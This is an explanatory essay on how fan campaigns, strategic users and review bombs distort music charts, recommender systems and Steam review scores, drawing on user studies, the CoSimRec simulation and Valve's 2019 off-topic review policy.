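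A service could survey a campaign's participants, the only people who can say whether their enthusiasm is sincere, but their organiser can tell them what to answer. Randomly chosen listeners, like the raters X asks to judge particular notes, are much harder to coach, but they can report only their own views.

Disclosure helps when someone has paid for the support or hidden the organiser. It does little here, because the reluctant participants received no money and may know who is running the campaign, so they could disclose only that they don't much like the song.

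### What happens when people know what counts

All of this evidence weakens once people know the ranking uses it. A fan club that learns about the one-month check can send its members a reminder after a month. If 90 per cent of the reluctant participants then return, they will look more devoted than the real fans did.

Many people consider what the algorithm will do next when they react to a recommendation. Recommender models often leave this out. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, by Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, describes the usual assumption that a person would react to a recommendation in the same way whatever algorithm had produced it.

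*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) surveyed TikTok users and found that nearly 60 per cent deliberately managed their feeds. One sometimes pressed "like" on animal and comedy videos they didn't enjoy, to get away from darker content. Another made sure to finish videos in the "correct" category, even uninteresting ones. Others avoided subjects they enjoyed, such as religion or hiking, because they didn't want TikTok to associate them with those subjects. None of these people was taking part in a campaign, but a system that treated their behaviour as direct evidence of their tastes would get those tastes wrong.

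Haupt and colleagues built a model in which a platform records what people consume during a learning period and uses this to choose later recommendations. If the platform assumes that everyone consumes what they like, people with minority tastes have a reason to exaggerate them. They consume too much of the content associated with their group, including items they dislike, and may avoid mainstream items they would enjoy. A jazz lover might skip a pop hit for fear of being recommended only pop.

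They propose three remedies. The platform can recommend minority content more often than the records alone justify. It can promise to ignore people's consumption of universally popular items, so that the jazz lover can play the hit safely. Or it can choose the items in the learning period more carefully, so that people enjoy them and react in informative ways. The promise works by removing the reason to distort behaviour. That is harder to do with a fan campaign, because a chart has to count plays of the songs it ranks.

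In one experiment, a small change in what people were told about an algorithm was enough to change their behaviour. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) recruited 750 people to use a music player for two five-minute sessions and analysed the results for 657 of them. The player chose songs at random, so participants' behaviour could not affect what they heard. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing new.

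Participants who thought likes mattered liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time mattered. The researchers also told half of all participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end. This half gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others and skipped 3.0 more songs within five seconds.

Hints in the instructions can't fully explain the participants' behaviour, because those who were told only about listening time gave fewer likes than those who were told nothing, although their instructions never mentioned likes. Average listening times did not differ significantly between the three groups, perhaps because sitting through a dull song takes minutes longer than clicking "like". In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they adapted their behaviour on real platforms too.

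A small calculation shows how a measure gets worse as more people aim at it. Let a song's score be its real appeal plus the effort its supporters put into raising the score, and suppose that effort is unrelated to appeal. The correlation between score and appeal is then

σₐ / √(σₐ² + σₑ²)

where σₐ is how much songs vary in appeal (their standard deviation) and σₑ is how much they vary in supporters' effort. If nobody makes an effort, the correlation is 1. If effort varies as much as appeal does, it falls to 0.71, and if effort varies three times as much, it falls to 0.32. The songs are no better or worse than before, but their scores say much less about them.

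Defenders of organising would dispute the assumption that effort is unrelated to appeal, since people work harder for songs they love. To the extent that they are right, the correlation falls less. A service can also favour behaviour that is tedious to fake. Playing a song every week for a year is no effort for a devoted fan and would bore a reluctant participant, but the ranking would then be a year out of date. Keeping the formula secret would probably help only briefly, because Chinese fan clubs already test what each platform counts and revise their tutorials accordingly.

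### Trying the song on outsiders

A service can play the song to people outside the campaign rather than rely on the participants. For each song, it picks 10,000 outsiders at random and records how many listen to the end. Suppose 30 per cent finish a typical song, but only 8 per cent finish the campaign's song.

Luck can't explain the gap. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.08 × 0.92/10,000 + 0.30 × 0.70/10,000) = 0.0053

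or about half a percentage point, and the gap is 22 points. Even 100 listeners per song would normally be enough to reveal a difference this large, since the standard error would be about 5 points.

As with the ratings that X requests, the fans can't choose who takes part, so a small campaign would barely affect the result. To raise the completion rate from 8 to 30 per cent, a campaign would need to recruit about 24 per cent of the service's users, and a song with that much support arguably deserves to be recommended.

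But the test doesn't measure sincerity. An outsider who hears the song doesn't know why other people play it, so the result would be the same whether its 1,000 supporters were devoted or reluctant. A catchy song with paid supporters would pass, while an album of throat singing might get 8 per cent even though its 1,000 fans love it and play it every day. The test predicts how much other people will enjoy the music, which is useful to a recommender but doesn't help a chart company determine whether the plays it has already counted were genuine.

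A sincere niche can do better if the service looks at who finished the song. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 outsiders regularly listen to folk music.

| | Folk listeners who finish (of 500) | Other outsiders who finish (of 9,500) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throat-singing album track | 300 (60%) | 500 (5%) | 8% |
| Campaigned song with little appeal to anyone | 40 (8%) | 760 (8%) | 8% |

The service should recommend the throat singing to folk listeners and no one else. But it has to define that audience by what people played before the campaign, because a test on "people who play this artist" would mostly sample the fan club.

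Even then, some niches are too small for the sample. If only one listener in 10,000 likes throat singing, a trial on 10,000 people will reach about one of them. Larger trials also produce more poor recommendations, because more people are given songs they don't finish. If a service received 50,000 new songs a day and tried each on 10,000 people, it would need 500 million trial plays a day. Testing each song on 100 people would take five million, and the service could save the bigger trials for songs whose position is in dispute.

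People can also aim to get songs played to the end, for instance by writing shorter ones. Outsiders also think about how their choices affect their own feeds. Some participants in the study by Cen and colleagues ignored content they liked so as not to get too much of it, so a song that many people secretly enjoy could do worse in the trial than it should.

### How coordinated content spreads

Without a trial of this kind, the campaign's effect on outsiders depends heavily on how the recommender works. *CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) simulated such a campaign with 200 users and 1,000 items, using starting data from real collections of news reading, film ratings and music listening. In each of 30 rounds, coordinated accounts engaged with the campaign's 40 items, the recommender gave every other user a list of ten items, and those users' simulated reactions fed into the next round.

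Li and colleagues measured the share of places on other users' lists that went to the campaign's items, then subtracted the share in a matching run without the campaign. The table gives the increase in percentage points.

| Recommender | News | Films | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Most popular items first | 2.6 | 14.1 | 47.0 |
| Mix of popularity, personal match, freshness and other signals | 8.4 | 15.6 | 39.4 |

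In the music data, ranking by popularity gave the campaign nearly five extra places on each list of ten. The random recommender gave it none because it ignored all activity, but a purely random feed would be useless for finding good music. The outsider trial also chooses its audience at random, but it then takes that audience's reactions into account.

Personalisation did not reliably protect other users. Compared with the popularity ranking, the mixed recommender spread the campaign less in music, but more in news and slightly more in films. Li and colleagues suggest that music may have been so vulnerable because people habitually return to the same artists, though they did not test this. The figures would be lower on a larger service if the campaign stayed the same size.

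A recommender that learns from the network of links between users and films was more resistant. Li and colleagues added fake profiles that rated a target film alongside popular ones. These profiles had practically no effect at injection rates of up to 15 per cent, and at 25 per cent they raised the film's share by about 3.5 points. Profiles that rated only the target had almost no effect at any injection rate. In the playlist study, far smaller groups of simulated fans could succeed by placing a song carefully. Li and colleagues tried only one way of choosing the accompanying films, so the 25 per cent figure is not a general safety margin.

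They also compared ways of limiting a campaign's reach:

- **Penalising synchronised activity** reduced it in all six combinations of dataset and recommender that they tested.
- **Giving popularity less weight** had very uneven effects, partly because it also held back items that were popular without a campaign.
- **Making lists more varied, or penalising items with similar content,** made matters slightly worse on average. These methods can remove the campaign's competitors from a list without lowering the campaign's own scores.
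- **Penalising items with low credibility** cut the campaign's share by more than 98 per cent in several cases. But the simulation supplied the credibility scores using its knowledge of which items belonged to the campaign, which no real platform would have.

The penalty on synchronised activity looks the most practical, but the simulation assumed that the platform could measure synchronisation without error. The penalty would also treat devoted and reluctant fans alike, because both would be synchronised. Li and colleagues note that fans, civic movements and people responding to emergencies all synchronise their activity, and recommend using synchronisation signals to slow content down or prompt a review, rather than to suppress it automatically.

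### Steam and off-topic reviews

Valve wants the review score on Steam, its large online shop for computer games, to show whether people who buy a game will be happy with it. This target doesn't depend on whether reviewers are sincere. A real customer can write a sincere review that doesn't help predict whether buyers will be happy, for example if they are angry about something the publisher did with a different game.

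Customers mark a game as recommended or not, and Steam calculates a score from the totals. According to Valve's Steamworks documentation, *User Reviews*, anyone who has played a game through Steam may review it, but only reviews from accounts that bought it there count towards the score. This keeps out most fake accounts, but not real buyers with other grievances. For *Dataset of Negative Reviews from Steam and Metacritic*, Gutiérrez-Manjón, Gómez García and Bonales Daimiel (2026) collected 18,250 negative reviews of six games to study review bombing and "anti-woke" complaints, and 13,095 of them came from verified Steam buyers. They chose the games for this purpose, so the proportion means little, but many paying customers clearly take part in these disputes.

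Valve introduced its rule on review bombs in March 2019. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *Steam removes "off-topic review bombs" from overall game review scores*, Valve defined a review bomb as a large number of reviews in a short time, aimed at lowering a game's score. A bomb is off-topic if it concerns something "unrelated to the likelihood that future purchasers will be happy". When Valve finds an off-topic bomb, it marks the period and leaves every review from that period out of the score, but the reviews stay on the site.

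GamingOnLinux's *Valve making steps to address off topic review bombs on Steam* (2019) pointed out that the rule discards sincere reviews too. Valve explained that its staff could investigate the cause of a bomb but couldn't read every review, and that bombs tend to be "temporary distortions" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Valve takes steps against Steam review bombs*). Suppose a game has 9,000 positive reviews and 1,000 negative ones, for a score of 90 per cent. In one fortnight it gets 2,000 angry reviews about the publisher's politics and 300 ordinary ones, of which 270 are positive. Counting everything would lower the score to about 75 per cent. Leaving out the whole fortnight keeps it at 90, the same score as leaving out only the angry reviews. But if an update had broken the game during that fortnight, the score would also leave out the complaints that future buyers most needed to know about.

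Under this rule, the rate at which reviews arrive matters as well as their relevance. According to Steamworks, a single off-topic review becomes less visible but still counts towards the score. Valve excludes off-topic reviews from the score only when they arrive in an unusual burst. It therefore accepts some irrelevant reviews in the score and intervenes when enough arrive at once to mislead people.

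Valve also held "long debates" over the relevance of complaints about digital rights management (DRM), the software that restricts copying, and about changes to licence agreements. Kotaku Australia reports that Valve classed both as off-topic because the "general" Steam player cares less about them. Yet Valve tells developers on Steamworks that reviews based on a company's business practices are "valid feedback". A player who can't run a game because of its DRM would surely consider the DRM relevant to whether they are happy with their purchase.

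Valve first applied the new rule to older games in the Borderlands series, after buyers protested that Borderlands 3 would be sold only through a rival shop, according to Game Developer's *Valve wasn't 'really sure what to do' following Assassin's Creed Unity*. The best-known dispute came in April 2019, within weeks of the rule's introduction. After fire damaged Notre-Dame in Paris, the publisher Ubisoft briefly gave away Assassin's Creed Unity, which contains a detailed model of the cathedral. The free copies weren't on Steam, but the game received hundreds of positive reviews there (Khan, 2019, *Valve Was Not Sure What To Do About Positive Review Bombing*). Many of the reviewers were thanking Ubisoft.

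Valve let these reviews count. Gamereactor's *Steam users reverse review bomb Assassin's Creed Unity* objected that Valve should have filtered them out by its own standards, as it had with Borderlands. Valve admitted it was "not really sure what to do". It said marking the reviews as off-topic would lower the score by only 1.3 per cent, with no significant effect on the game's visibility in the shop (Kotaku). It also argued that the fire had changed the game's context, so people might now get more out of the game (quoted in Twinfinite).

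That argument holds for a review that praises the chance to walk around the cathedral, since a future buyer can do the same, but not for one that only thanks Ubisoft for its generosity, which is as uninformative about the game as the Borderlands protests were. Part of the problem was that Valve had defined a review bomb as an attempt to lower a score. That excluded a flood of irrelevant praise, although it could mislead buyers just as much.

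Steam can at least examine what upset or pleased reviewers, because they write it down. A music chart could not apply the same test, because a play of a song comes with no explanation. Review bombing has also continued. Milburn (2026), in *Dead by Daylight and TheBurntPeanut DLC Controversy Exposes the Growing Power*, describes a dispute that November over a popular streamer's association with the game Dead by Daylight. Valve tells developers that a surge usually subsides within days and that it has seen no correlation between review bombs and sales.

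Customers who disagree with Valve about relevance can change a setting in their store preferences so that off-topic review bombs count in every score they see. Someone who cares about DRM can then see a different score from someone who doesn't. The store also marks the pages of affected games, and the graph of reviews shows which period Valve has left out. Most people probably never change the setting, so Valve's judgement still decides what they see.
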